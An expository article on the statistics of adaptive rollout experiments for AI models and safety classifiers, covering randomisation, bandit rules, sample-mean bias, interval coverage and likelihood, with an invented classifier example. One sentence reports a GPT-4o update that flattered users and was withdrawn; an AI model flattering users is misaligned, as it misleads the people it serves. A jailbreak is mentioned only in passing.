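# Comparing Deployed AI Models and Safety Measures with Adaptive Online Experiments: When the Causal Conclusions Are Valid

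## What a rollout experiment compares

A rollout experiment compares two versions of a system on live traffic while the developer is still deciding how widely to release the newer one. In an AI product, the new version may be a language model, a system prompt (the standing instructions a chatbot receives before the user's first message) or a safety classifier (a model that screens conversations and blocks harmful ones). The developer gives the new version to some users, keeps the others on the old one, and compares the results. Web companies tested page layouts and search rankings this way long before chatbots, and most of the vocabulary comes from them.

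AI developers also test new versions before any user sees them. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Offline Evals Alone?*, an article from the music service Spotify, compares these offline evaluations with A/B tests. An offline evaluation runs the new version on a fixed set of sample prompts, often with other models grading the answers. An A/B test gives the new version to a random group of real users and compares their behaviour with that of users on the old one. Offline evaluations are faster, but Schultzberg argues that a team can rely on them alone only under strong assumptions, which are hard to verify and can stop holding over time. Microsoft's Brendan Burns (2025) gives another reason to measure on real traffic in *Safe Evaluation and Rollout of AI Models*. A new model usually makes some responses better and others worse, so a team can detect a regression only in aggregate.

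Early results usually influence how the rest of the experiment is run. If the new version looks good at 5% of traffic, the developer may move it to 50%. This is sensible, but the textbook formulas for averages and confidence intervals assume that the later part of the experiment doesn't depend on the earlier part.

### Arms, units and potential outcomes

The arms of a rollout experiment are the versions being compared, and the units are what the developer assigns to those arms, which may be users, conversations or single requests. In a test of a new safety classifier against an old one, for example, the unit could be a conversation, with an outcome of 1 if a harmful reply reaches the user and 0 if none does. Each conversation i has two potential outcomes, Y_i(1) if the new classifier screens it and Y_i(0) if the old one does. The effect of the new classifier on that conversation is the difference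 Y_i(1) − Y_i(0). Nobody can observe this difference, because only one classifier's decision takes effect in each conversation.

What an experiment can estimate is the mean of these differences over all n units, the average treatment effect:

ATE = (1/n) × Σ [Y_i(1) − Y_i(0)]

When the outcome is harm, a negative value favours the new classifier. The notation assumes that a conversation's outcome depends on its own arm and not on the arms assigned to other conversations.

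The choice of unit affects how much evidence an experiment provides. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a production test of three variants of a chat model. The developers assigned users at random, and each arm received at least a million prompts. The more aggressively optimised of the two new variants drew 28% more "love" reactions than the baseline. All of one user's prompts went to the same arm, so the prompts are not independent draws, and the precision of the result depends largely on the number of users.

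### Why the assignment has to be random

Suppose a developer handles 100,000 conversations, of which 20,000 come from a high-risk group of accounts. Under the old classifier, harm gets through in 4% of the high-risk conversations and 0.25% of the others, or 1% overall. The new classifier halves both rates, so the average treatment effect is a fall of half a percentage point. The developer sends 16,000 of the high-risk conversations and 8,000 of the others to the new classifier because it wants protection where the risk is greatest.

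The new classifier then lets harm through in 330 of its 24,000 conversations (1.375%), and the old one in 340 of its 76,000 (0.45%). The new classifier's harm rate is about three times as high, even though it is the better classifier. The conversations it screened would have had a harm rate of 2.75% under the old classifier, so it reduced their rate by 1.375 points. But they were also riskier to begin with, since 2.75% is 2.30 points above the rate for the conversations that stayed with the old classifier. This difference in risk outweighs the new classifier's benefit and leaves its harm rate 0.93 points higher. Statisticians call this confounding, because riskiness influences both the arm and the outcome.

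Suppose a random draw instead sends each conversation to the new classifier with a probability of 24%, whatever its source. On average, the new arm then receives 4,800 high-risk conversations and 19,200 others, and harm gets through in 120 of them, or 0.5%. In the old arm, harm gets through in 760 of 76,000, or 1%. The difference between these rates is the average treatment effect. Randomising works because the draw is unrelated to the potential outcomes, so both arms receive the same mix of units on average, even in characteristics that nobody measured. Chance imbalances remain, and confidence intervals express the uncertainty they create.

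The chance that the draw assigns unit i to the new version is called the allocation probability, g_i. It can differ between units, as long as the experimenter knows it and it is neither 0 nor 1. If the developer in the first scenario had assigned conversations at random, with an 80% chance of the new version for high-risk conversations and 10% for the rest, the arms would have had the same misleading totals. But comparing the arms within each group would have shown the halving, and the developer could have used the known probabilities to combine the groups correctly.

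In practice, developers usually make the random draw by calculation. Meta's *A/B testing Llama in production*, a guide for developers who build on Llama models, recommends assigning each user by a hash of a stable identifier. A hash function turns the identifier into an effectively arbitrary number, and users whose number falls in, say, the lowest 5% of the range get the new version on every visit. If the developer later widens that range to 50%, the first users keep the new version and are not randomized again.

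### Five ways to introduce a new version

Developers introduce new versions in at least five ways. These differ in whether a random draw picks the arm, and in whether outcomes already seen change the probabilities:

| Practice | How much traffic the new version gets | Randomised comparison? | Adaptive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed A/B test | A share that the developer chooses beforehand and keeps | Yes | No |
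| Scheduled ramp | A share that rises on dates chosen beforehand | Yes, if a random draw picks the users and the old version runs alongside | No |
| Gated ramp | A share that rises only if live metrics pass a check | Yes, on the same condition | Yes |
| Bandit | A share that an algorithm recalculates from the outcomes so far | Yes, while every arm keeps a chance above zero | Yes |
| Shadow deployment | A copy of live requests, with no effect on users | No | No |

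*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes fixed A/B tests of every model update to Meta's social chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta typically gave the new model to a random 10% of users, reserved another 10% as the control arm and measured the results over one week. Among users in such a test, g_i is one half throughout. "Engagement breadth" is the percentage difference between the arms in users' average share of active days. Seven of the eight models deployed after the public launch outperformed the baseline.

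Their second measure, "engagement depth", is the average amount of use among people who used the product during the week. If a new model attracts light users who would otherwise have stayed away, average depth falls even though nobody used the product less. Randomisation makes the full arms comparable, but it doesn't ensure that subgroups the new version helped to form are comparable.

A scheduled ramp, also called a phased release or staged rollout, expands the audience at preset times. *Balancing Risk and Reward* (2023) gives the example of Apple's App Store, which offers a seven-day phased release. The paper reserves "controlled rollout" for a phased release combined with A/B tests. The distinction is useful because a ramp without a proper control group limits damage but does not estimate the effect of the change. *Quantifying the Value of Iterative Experimentation* (2021) treats the whole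 release as a series of experiments. The steps below 50% contain risk, while the 50% step gives the most precise estimate because an even split minimises the variance of the comparison. According to *SQR* (2018), LinkedIn divided its process in a similar way, with a first phase for limiting risk and a second for precise measurement.

A ramp is adaptive if live outcomes determine whether the next step happens. Meta's guide recommends an adaptive ramp that starts the new version at 1–5% of traffic and increases the share if "guardrail" metrics, such as the rate of harmful responses, stay stable. Outsiders cannot always tell whether a ramp is adaptive. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (2019) offers three rules for moving up, based on time, statistical power and risk. The time-based rule follows a schedule, so it is not adaptive. The risk-based rule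 is adaptive because it uses Bayesian inference to update its estimate of the danger as data arrive. The power-based rule is adaptive only if the platform keeps revising the required sample size from live data instead of fixing it beforehand.

A bandit adjusts the allocation continuously or in many small steps. The name comes from the problem of choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. In Thompson sampling, a common version, the algorithm keeps a probability distribution for each arm's success rate, draws one value from each distribution and sends the next unit to the arm with the highest draw. Each arm's chance of receiving the next unit therefore equals the probability, given the data so far, that it is the best arm. *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (2026) documents a deployment of this kind on Ax, Meta's open-source platform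 for adaptive experiments, though it compared advertisements rather than versions of a model. The deployment split the first batch of traffic evenly and shifted later batches away from the weaker advertisements.

In a shadow deployment, the old and new classifiers process the same conversations, but only the old classifier's verdicts take effect. The developer can compare the two sets of verdicts without randomisation but cannot observe how users would have reacted to the new classifier, whether by rephrasing a blocked request or by giving up.

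### What AI developers have documented

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published after the company withdrew an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, describes A/B tests as following offline evaluations, expert trials and safety checks. A small number of users receive the candidate model, and OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The account does not give the share of users or the length of the tests, and it does not describe a rule for changing the split during a test in response to its results.

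On 2 September 2025, OpenAI announced that it was buying Statsig, whose platform for A/B tests and feature flags (switches that turn a version on for a chosen share of users) it already used. The deal was subject to regulatory approval, according to the announcement, *Vijaye Raji to become CTO of Applications with acquisition of Statsig* (2025). OpenAI's undated job advertisement, *Engineering Manager, Core Experimentation*, describes Statsig as part of the company. It says that teams including ChatGPT, the coding product Codex, subscriptions, developer products and "model measurement" use the platform to introduce capabilities safely, measure their impact and roll changes forward or back. The platform could therefore support a gated ramp, but the advertisement does not describe how any particular model release proceeded.

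xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025) leaves similar gaps. It reports a "silent rollout" in which preliminary builds took a growing share of traffic over two weeks. The new model beat its predecessor in 64.78% of blind pairwise comparisons on live traffic. xAI did not disclose what decided each increase, so the ramp could have been scheduled or gated. The new arm may also have changed during the rollout, since the report refers to "builds" in the plural. *Quantifying the Value of Iterative Experimentation* notes that practitioners assume a feature stays the same throughout its release, and that strictly speaking an updated feature should begin a new cycle.

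At Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, the arm changes by design. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe training the company's Composer model on live users' reactions and shipping a new checkpoint as often as every five hours. Live outcomes therefore shape the model, but offline evaluations decide whether each checkpoint ships. Jackson and colleagues also report A/B results for Composer 1.5, including a 3.13% drop in dissatisfied follow-up messages, but not how they divided the traffic.

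The closest example of a team using live results to choose between versions comes from Ash, a mental-health chatbot. In *SAGE*, Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026) ran eight cycles of tests on its system prompt, each comparing one to three candidate prompts with the current one for about 48 hours. They excluded candidates that did worse on offline checks for safety and sycophancy, then promoted the remaining candidate that most increased the share of users returning the next day. If none increased it, they kept the current prompt. The winners' measured gains compound to an increase of 29.4%, or 13.2% after correcting for the use of the same measurements to pick the winners. The adaptation happened mostly between cycles. Within a cycle, the only documented response to live data was an automatic rollback if safety indicators deteriorated.

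OpenAI's GPT-5 used a router to send each request either to a fast model or to a slower reasoning model, and OpenAI trained the router continuously on signals such as users switching models, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card*. This differs from a rollout experiment because the two models worked side by side in one product and neither was a new version being tested against the other, although OpenAI planned to merge their capabilities into a single model later. The router also chose between them based on the content of the request, which introduces confounding that random assignment would remove.

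A limited search found no public account of an AI developer letting live outcomes set the split of traffic between model versions, though developers may well do this without publishing it. Meta's guide suggests Thompson sampling as an advanced option, but this is advice to others. The guide's list of fields to log for each interaction includes the arm but not the allocation probability. An analyst can recover that probability from the settings if the split is fixed, but a bandit changes it from batch to batch, so it may be lost. Commercial tools are making live tests easier to run. InfoQ's *Datadog Brings Production Experimentation to AI Agent Observability* (2026) reported in November that Datadog, a monitoring company, has begun to let engineers compare versions of an AI agent on production traffic, although Datadog's *Experiments* documentation still lists the feature as a preview.

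### A running example

No developer has published the full record of an adaptive rollout between model versions, so the example here is invented. A developer tests a new safety classifier against the old one over two periods of 100,000 conversations each. The conversation is the unit of randomization, and the system makes a separate random draw to assign each one to an arm, either the new classifier or the old. An arm's harm rate is the share of its conversations in which a harmful reply reaches the user. The same grader judges both arms.

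In the first period, every conversation has a 5% chance of going to the new classifier, so g_i = 0.05. About 5,000 conversations go to the new classifier and 95,000 to the old one. The developer then compares the two observed harm rates. If the new classifier's rate was no higher than the old one's, g_i rises to 0.5 for the second period, and each classifier receives about 50,000 conversations. Otherwise g_i stays at 0.05. Over both periods, the new classifier handles about 55,000 conversations if g_i rises and about 10,000 if it doesn't.

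The check between the periods is noisier than you might expect from the volume of traffic. If the true harm rate is 1% in both arms, the new arm produces about 50 harmful conversations in the first period, give or take 7, and the new classifier passes about half the time by chance. If its true rate is 1.2%, a fifth higher than the old one's, it still passes about one time in ten. The developer knows g_i for every conversation in the second period, but only after the first period's results are in.

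## How adaptive allocation distorts ordinary averages

In the running example, the new classifier handles about 55,000 conversations if its first 5,000 go well and about 10,000 if they go badly. Its observed harm rate, averaged over those conversations, would be unbiased in a fixed A/B test, but is generally biased when early outcomes affect how many conversations the average includes. The size and direction of the bias depend on the rule that turns outcomes into allocation probabilities.

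### Rules for choosing the next allocation

Robertson, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials*, call a procedure response-adaptive if the chance that unit i gets arm k depends on both the assignments and the outcomes of the units before it:

g_i(k) = Pr(unit i gets arm k | assignments and outcomes of units 1 to i − 1)

Thompson sampling comes from William Thompson's 1933 proposal for allocating patients to treatments. For a yes/no outcome, the algorithm keeps a distribution over each arm's success rate. This distribution usually starts as Beta(1, 1), which treats every rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely, and becomes Beta(1 + s, 1 + f) after s successes and f failures. For each new user, the algorithm draws a rate from every arm's distribution and assigns the user to the arm with the highest draw. The outcome then updates that arm's distribution.

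Suppose two arms have had one user each, and arm A's user succeeded while arm B's failed. The posterior distributions are then Beta(2, 1) for arm A and Beta(1, 2) for arm B. A draw from the first exceeds a draw from the second with probability 5/6, so the next user has a 5/6 chance of getting arm A, which is a large shift after two outcomes. Thompson sampling shifts this quickly because it is designed to improve outcomes for users in the experiment rather than to make the estimate precise.

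Several variants limit how much the algorithm adapts, to protect the later analysis. *Algorithm for Adaptive Experiments that Trade-off Statistical Analysis with Reward* (Li, Nogas and colleagues, 2021) compares three of them. One caps each arm's allocation probability, and another assigns a fixed share of users by coin flip. The third, which the paper proposes, draws a value from each arm and flips a fair coin if the two values differ by less than a chosen threshold. Otherwise it makes fresh draws and follows Thompson sampling. It therefore behaves like an ordinary A/B test when the arms look similar, which is when a wrong choice harms users least.

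Upper confidence bound (UCB) rules pick the arm that could plausibly be the best. Xu and Yang (2022), in *On the Advances and Challenges of Adaptive Online Testing*, give the bound for arm k as

UCB_k = m_k + √(2σ² ln(1/δ) / n_k)

where m_k is the arm's average so far, n_k is its number of users, σ limits how widely outcomes spread, and δ is a small probability. For a yes/no outcome, σ = 0.5 is always large enough. Take δ = 0.05, and suppose the old version has succeeded with 60% of 1,000 users and the new one with 55% of 100. The bounds are about 0.64 and 0.67, so the next user gets the new version despite its lower average. The second term shrinks as users arrive, and the rule moves on once the new version has had a proper try. UCB also serves the users in the experiment. Unlike Thompson sampling, it involves no random draw, so given the data so far each arm's allocation probability is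 either 0 or 1.

The Gittins index is also the arm's average plus a bonus that shrinks with n_k. Its bonus comes from solving for the policy that maximises total expected outcomes when later users count slightly less than earlier ones.

Neyman allocation ignores the users' interests and aims at precision. If the outcomes in the two arms have standard deviations σ_1 and σ_0, the variance of the difference between the arm averages is

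σ_1²/n_1 + σ_0²/n_0

For a fixed total number of units, this is smallest when n_1/n_0 = σ_1/σ_0. The arm with noisier outcomes gets more units. The developer doesn't know the standard deviations beforehand, so the rule estimates them from the data so far and updates the shares, which makes it adaptive.

For an outcome with rate p, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). If the old classifier lets harm through in 1% of conversations and the new one in 0.5%, the standard deviations are about 0.100 and 0.071. Neyman allocation then sends 41% of the traffic to the new classifier and 59% to the old one, which lets more harm through. This lowers the variance by only about 3% compared with an even split.

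Covariate-adjusted rules also base the allocation probability on characteristics of the unit, such as whether a conversation comes from a high-risk account. The simplest version runs one of the rules above separately within each group. Whether this benefits users or improves precision depends on the rule. Thompson sampling, for example, could quickly shift high-risk conversations to the new classifier while the rest stayed evenly split. To avoid confounding, the analyst then has to account for the group when comparing the arms.

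### Three users and two identical arms

A very small experiment is enough to show what these rules can do to an average. Two identical arms, A and B, each succeed with probability 0.5. Each gets one user. A third user then goes to the arm that is ahead with probability 0.8, or to either arm with equal probability if they are tied. With a success counted as 1 and a failure as 0, there are four equally likely starts:

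| First outcomes (A, B) | Chance that A gets the third user | Expected final average of A |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| 1, 0 | 0.8 | 0.800 |
| 0, 1 | 0.2 | 0.050 |
| 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.125 |

In the second row, for instance, A gets the third user 80% of the time. Its average is then equally likely to stay at 1 or fall to 0.5, so its expected value is 0.75. The other 20% of the time, its average stays at 1. The entry in the last column is therefore 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.8. The mean of that column is 0.4625, which is below arm A's true success rate of 0.5.

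Every user still succeeds with probability 0.5. The bias arises because the rule corrects high early averages more often than low ones. After a first success, arm A's average is 1, and another user lowers it by 0.25 in expectation; after a first failure, its average is 0, and another user raises it by 0.25 in expectation. But arm A gets the third user 65% of the time after a success and only 35% of the time after a failure, so its final average is too low in expectation.

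The bias grows as the rule reacts more strongly to the outcomes. If the third user always goes to the leader, the expected average falls to 0.4375. Thompson sampling, which sends the third user to the leader with probability 5/6, gives 0.4583. If the third user's arm doesn't depend on the outcomes, the expected average is 0.5.

Because the arms are identical, both have an expected average of 0.4625, and the difference between them is still correct on average. Under the 0.8 rule, an arm with success rate p has a bias of −0.15 × p(1 − p), which is largest in size for rates near one half. If the true rates are 0.9 and 0.5, the expected averages are 0.8865 and 0.4625, so the better arm's estimated lead averages 0.424, while its true lead is 0.4.

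### How general the bias is

*Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (Nie, Tian and colleagues, 2017) proves that this downward bias occurs for a broad class of allocation rules, not just in the toy example. Rules in this class have two properties. The first, "Exploit", is that if the rule would pick an arm with a given average, it would also pick that arm if its average were higher and everything else were unchanged. The second is that when the rule passes over an arm, that arm's data don't affect which other arm it picks. Under such a rule, the expected sample mean of every arm at any fixed time is at or below its true mean. The two are equal only if the number of units assigned to an arm doesn't depend on that arm's outcomes. With two arms, Exploit alone is enough. The proof covers a UCB algorithm and "greedy" allocation, which always picks the current leader, and the paper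 extends it to Thompson sampling.

The bias can be large in small experiments. Nie, Tian and colleagues simulated two normally distributed arms with means of 1.0 and 0.75 and a standard deviation of 1. After eight observations, the bias was between −0.25 and −0.29, about as large as the true difference between the arms. Under greedy allocation, it was still −0.20 after 1,000 observations, because an arm that starts badly may never be sampled again. The bias essentially vanished in long runs of a rule that picked an arm at random 10% of the time. A developer who keeps a minimum share of traffic on both versions gets some of the same protection.

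Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, give an exact formula. Let N be the number of units an arm receives, S the sum of their outcomes, and m = S/N the sample mean. Each outcome has expectation μ whatever happened before it, so E[S] = μE[N]. Since S = mN, the covariance of m and N is

Cov(m, N) = E[mN] − E[m]E[N] = (μ − E[m]) × E[N]

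and rearranging gives the bias:

E[m] − μ = −Cov(m, N) / E[N]

In the three-user example, the covariance is 0.05625 and the expected number of users in each arm is 1.5, so the bias is −0.0375, as before. The formula gives the direction of the bias under other rules too. Under Neyman allocation on a rare harm, the bias is also negative, so measured harm rates are too low on average. A high early harm rate raises the estimated standard deviation, so that arm gets more conversations, while a low early rate brings fewer and tends to stay uncorrected. Thompson sampling moves traffic away from harm, so measured harm rates are too high on average.

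Shin and colleagues object to the title of Nie, Tian and colleagues' paper because its theorem concerns an arm and a time fixed in advance. If the experimenter stops when the results look good, or picks out the winning arm afterwards, the bias is upward instead of downward. In the three-user example, each arm has an expected average of 0.4625, but whichever arm has the higher average at the end has an expected average of 0.7125. Developers are usually most interested in the winner, so they can't safely assume that adaptive data underestimate the effect. Shin and colleagues prove that one popular algorithm for finding the best arm always overestimates the arm it reports, even though its sampling rule alone would push the averages down.

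The bias is much smaller in the running example. Suppose both classifiers have a true harm rate of 1%. When the new one fails the check, its measured rate in the first period averages about 1.11%, and another 5,000 conversations bring its overall rate only halfway back to 1%, to about 1.055%. When it passes, its first-period rate averages about 0.89%, and 50,000 more conversations bring its overall rate to about 0.99%. Each outcome happens about half the time, so the new classifier's measured harm rate averages about 1.02%. The old classifier's average stays almost exactly at 1% because it gets so much traffic either way.

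On average, then, the comparison makes the new classifier look about 0.02 percentage points worse than an identical old one. The standard error of the difference is between 0.05 and 0.10 points, so in a single rollout the bias is hard to distinguish from noise. The bias matters more to a developer who averages many rollouts, because averaging reduces only the noise.

Experimenters can avoid the bias by keeping some data out of the allocation decisions. In a version that Nie, Tian and colleagues tested, the experimenter takes two observations from the chosen arm each time, lets only the first influence later allocation and estimates the mean from the second. The resulting average is unbiased but uses only half the data. In most of their small simulations, its mean squared error, which combines bias and variance, was somewhat higher than that of the ordinary average.

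### When the test statistic is not normal

Even an average with little bias can have a misleading confidence interval. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, which assumes that estimates from repeated experiments would be normally distributed around the truth. Adaptive allocation can make this distribution non-normal, even in large samples.

*Inference for Batched Bandits* (Zhang, Janson and Murphy, 2020) studies experiments that update the allocation after each batch of units. If one arm is better and the rule keeps both allocation probabilities away from zero, the standardised difference in means approaches a normal distribution as the batches grow. This convergence fails when the arms are equally good, because the allocation still varies by chance however large the batches are. The paper proves this failure for Thompson sampling with only two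 batches, the first split evenly, and for other common rules.

A test of "no difference" assumes equal arms, so the failure directly affects its false-positive rate. Zhang and colleagues point out that, for any batch size, there is some non-zero difference at which the normal approximation is still poor, so the problem remains even if two versions of a real system are never exactly equal. In their simulations of Thompson sampling, 95% intervals contained the true difference less than 95% of the time when that difference was small relative to the noise. This case is realistic because many releases are modest improvements on their predecessors.

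Smith and Villar (2017), in *Bayesian adaptive bandit-based designs using the Gittins index for multi-armed trials*, simulated a clinical trial that used the Gittins index to allocate 116 patients between a control and an experimental treatment. When the treatments were equally good, the test statistic had a standard deviation of 1.37 instead of 1, and its distribution had two humps. One hump came from trials where the control arm started badly and the rule stopped assigning patients to it, which left its average low. The other came from trials where this happened to the experimental arm. The ordinary cut-off for a one-sided 5% test, 1.645, gave false positives about 11% of the time, and Smith and Villar had to raise it to 1.951 to bring the rate back to 5%.

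The share of the data collected before the decision also matters. Bibaut and Kallus (2024), in *Demistifying Inference after Adaptive Experiments*, consider an experiment that splits traffic evenly at first, then sends most of it to whichever of two equal arms is ahead. If the even split's share of the experiment shrinks toward zero as the experiment grows, an arm's sample mean is still approximately normal, because later data outweigh the early results that guided the choice. The normal approximation fails if the even split takes up half of the experiment.

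The running example has only one decision point, and the distortion is slight. With normal approximations for the two periods and equal true rates, a two-sided 5% test still gives a false positive in 5% of rollouts, because the check uses only the direction of the first-period difference. But the new classifier wrongly appears worse in about 3% of rollouts and better in about 2%. If its true harm rate is 0.14 points lower, a nominal 95% interval contains the true difference about 94% of the time. A bandit that updates after every batch has many more chances to react to noise.

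### Benefit to users against power

Moving users to the better arm has another cost, which no adjustment to the cut-off removes. The precision of a comparison depends heavily on the smaller arm, and a rule that serves users well makes that arm very small. The result is lower power, the chance of detecting a difference that really exists. Smith and Villar simulated 10,000 trials for each of several rules, with a true difference of 0.545 standard deviations and a separate cut-off for each rule to keep false positives near 5%:

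| Allocation rule | Patients on the better treatment | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Equal randomisation | 50.0% | 90.0% |
| Thompson sampling, damped | 73.2% | 87.2% |
| Thompson sampling, damped, updated every 20 patients | 69.6% | 88.2% |
| Upper confidence bound | 87.0% | 55.8% |
| Greedy | 76.2% | 17.2% |
| Gittins index | 87.9% | 23.7% |
| Gittins index with a random element | 87.6% | 54.9% |

The Gittins index gave 87.9% of patients the better treatment but detected the difference in fewer than a quarter of trials. Imbalance explains only part of the loss of power. A fixed split of 102 patients to 14 is about as unbalanced as the average trial under the index, yet the usual formula gives it about 60% power. The rest of the loss comes from the higher cut-off and from variation between trials, since the rule sometimes stops assigning patients to the better treatment early on. Adding a random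 element to the index more than doubled the power with almost no loss of benefit to patients.

Damped Thompson sampling seems to offer the best tradeoff in the table. It gave nearly three-quarters of patients the better treatment and lowered power by about three points. The damping explains much of this result. Smith and Villar raised each arm's probability of being best to the power t/2T, where t is the number of patients so far and T is the planned total, and then rescaled the results to add up to 1. Halfway through the trial, an arm with a 5/6 probability of being best would have a 60% chance of receiving the next patient. Without damping, the algorithm would shift patients faster and provide less information about the weaker arm.

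Robertson and colleagues describe a clinical trial in which adaptive allocation left almost no patients in one arm. In the 1980s, doctors compared ECMO, a form of life support, with conventional treatment for critically ill babies. The allocation rule worked like drawing balls from an urn, with each result adding balls for the treatment it favoured. All eleven babies who received ECMO survived, and the only baby who received conventional treatment died. The result was so hard to interpret that researchers ran a second trial with fixed randomisation, and opponents of adaptive allocation still cite the first one.

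Adaptive allocation doesn't always reduce power. *Statistical inference under response-adaptive experimental designs*, a systematic review from November 2026 by Song, Williams and colleagues, reports the Gittins result alongside a simulation by Zhu and Zhu of a covariate-adjusted design with 600 participants. That design reached 85.0% power, against 74.2% for complete randomisation, while sending 58.4% of participants to the better treatment. The false positive rate stayed close to 5% under both. But Zhu and Zhu analysed the adaptive trial with targeted maximum likelihood estimation, which fits a model of the outcome and then adjusts it to estimate the treatment effect, and the randomised trial with a simple t-test. Using participants' characteristics in the analysis can itself raise power, so the comparison doesn't show how much the allocation contributed. The design also shifted allocation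 far less than the Gittins index did.

The review covers 36 peer-reviewed studies published between 2010 and October 2025. Song and colleagues asked which statistical properties were relevant to each study and whether its authors had measured them numerically:

| Property | Studies where relevant | Studies that measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 32 | 26 |
| False-positive rate | 32 | 23 |
| Bias of the estimate | 35 | 8 |
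| Coverage of intervals | 12 | 5 |

This literature therefore offers developers much more help in deciding whether a new version is an improvement than in estimating the size of the improvement. The gap may be somewhat smaller than the counts suggest. Song and colleagues acknowledge that their search required terms related to hypothesis testing, so it may have missed studies that dealt only with estimation.

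Most of the evidence is also theoretical or simulated, and only five of the 36 studies report on an actual trial, trial design or deployed system. Practice in real trials may be less careful. The editorial *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* (not Robertson and colleagues' paper with the same main title) cites a review of 65 response-adaptive trials by Wilson and colleagues, who found a 22% reduction in the required sample size. However, 71% of the trials lacked clear details of how the statistics were implemented.

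All 36 studies in Song and colleagues' review come from health research, and none concerns an AI rollout. The theorems on bias apply to any arms that meet their conditions, but the simulation results depend on the size of the experiment and the kind of outcome. An AI developer may have a thousand times as many units as a clinical trial, which reduces most of these problems. The larger sample helps less with rare harms, because the precision of a harm rate depends mainly on the number of harmful cases. In the first period of the running example, the new classifier has only about 50 such cases.

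## What the likelihood of an adaptive experiment shows

Adaptive allocation can bias an average and change the coverage of a confidence interval, but it leaves the likelihood essentially unchanged. The likelihood is the probability of the recorded data, treated as a function of the unknown quantities. In the running example, these are the two classifiers' harm rates. Bayesian methods use the data only through the likelihood. Statisticians have long disagreed about whether an analyst may therefore ignore how the experiment allocated its units.

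### Three products

Each conversation arrives with some characteristics w_i, such as the account's risk group. The system then draws an arm a_i with probability g_i(a_i | w_i), and the outcome y_i follows. Zhang and van der Laan (2025), in *Efficient Statistical Estimation for Sequential Adaptive Experiments with Implications for Adaptive Designs*, multiply these steps over all n units to get the likelihood, on which they build a targeted maximum likelihood estimator:

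L = Π q_w(w_i) × Π g_i(a_i | w_i) × Π q_y(y_i | a_i, w_i)

Here q_w is the distribution of characteristics, and q_y is the distribution of outcomes given the arm and characteristics. The average treatment effect depends only on q_w and q_y. The allocation probability g_i depends on earlier outcomes, but those are already in the log when conversation i arrives, so the developer can calculate g_i without knowing the true harm rates.

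Suppose that in the first period of the running example, harm gets through in 40 of the new classifier's 5,000 conversations and 950 of the old one's 95,000. The new classifier passes the check, and g_i rises to 0.5. In the second period, harm gets through in 400 of its 50,000 conversations and 500 of the old one's 50,000. With true harm rates p_1 (new) and p_0 (old), and no recorded characteristics, the likelihood is

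[0.05^5000 × 0.95^95000 × 0.5^100000] × p_1^440 (1 − p_1)^54560 × p_0^1450 (1 − p_0)^143550

The data are about 150,000 times as probable if p_1 is 0.8% as they are if p_1 is 1%. The bracket is the same for both values, so it cancels from this ratio. A fixed A/B test with the same counts would give the same ratio. The bracket also cancels from a Bayesian posterior, which is the prior times the likelihood, rescaled to add up to 1.

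In observational studies, analysts have to estimate the allocation probabilities. According to *Posterior Predictive Propensity Scores and p-Values* (2022), the probabilities still cancel out of the posterior if the analyst's prior for them is independent of the priors for the outcomes and characteristics. A developer who sets the probabilities doesn't need this condition.

### The condition on the assignment

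The factorisation supports causal conclusions only under sequential exchangeability. Given the unit's recorded characteristics and the recorded history of the experiment, the assignment must be independent of the unit's potential outcomes:

Y_i(a) ⊥ A_i | w_i, data on units 1 to i − 1

A bandit and a gate that reads harm rates from the log both meet this condition, because they set the probabilities from recorded outcomes.

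An engineer who acts on unrecorded information can break it. Suppose the two classifiers are equally good, each letting harm through in 1% of ordinary conversations and 5% of those that use a new jailbreak, a prompt written to defeat the safeguards. In the second period, 10,000 of the 100,000 conversations use the jailbreak, all on one afternoon. A customer complains privately to an engineer, who raises the new classifier's share from 50% to 90% for that afternoon without recording the change.

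The new classifier then screens 45,000 ordinary conversations and 9,000 jailbreaks, and lets harm through in 900 of the 54,000 (1.67%). The old classifier screens 45,000 ordinary conversations and 1,000 jailbreaks, and lets harm through in 500 of the 46,000 (1.09%). The gap is about eight standard errors, although the classifiers are identical. More traffic of the same kind would make the wrong conclusion, that the new classifier is worse, look more certain.

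The analyst can correct for this if the log contains the share actually used. Among conversations with a 90% chance of the new classifier, both arms have a harm rate of 5%, because assignment was still random. But the analyst can no longer leave out the allocation probability, since it now helps predict the outcome. If the engineer had instead picked the riskiest conversations by hand, there would be no known probability to log.

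### Same likelihood, different averages

*Adaptive designs in clinical trials*, a guide to running and reporting such trials, defines unbiasedness and coverage as averages over many repetitions of a study under the same protocol. The allocation rule is part of that protocol, and it affects these averages by changing how often each possible set of results occurs.

The earlier experiment with three users and two arms, both with a success rate of 0.5, shows this. The table compares the 0.8 rule, which usually sends the third user to the leader, with a rule that always flips a coin. The upper limit is the 70th percentile of the posterior for arm A's success rate, starting from a uniform prior.

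| Arm A's successes | Estimate | 70% upper limit | Frequency with coin flip | Frequency with 0.8 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 1 | 0 | 0.45 | 25% | 32.5% |
| 1 of 1 | 1 | 0.84 | 25% | 17.5% |
| 0 of 2 | 0 | 0.33 | 12.5% | 8.75% |
| 1 of 2 | 0.5 | 0.64 | 25% | 25% |
| 2 of 2 | 1 | 0.89 | 12.5% | 16.25% |

The estimates and limits depend only on the likelihood and the prior, so for any given data they are the same under both rules. But the average estimate is 0.5 with the coin flip and 0.4625 with the 0.8 rule. The upper limit is too low whenever arm A has no successes, so its coverage is 62.5% with the coin flip and 58.75% with the 0.8 rule.

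A Bayesian can reply that the limit's 70% posterior probability is meant to be correct on average over the prior, not to equal the limit's coverage at every possible success rate. If arm A's true rate is drawn from the uniform prior before each experiment, the limit holds in exactly 70% of experiments under either rule.

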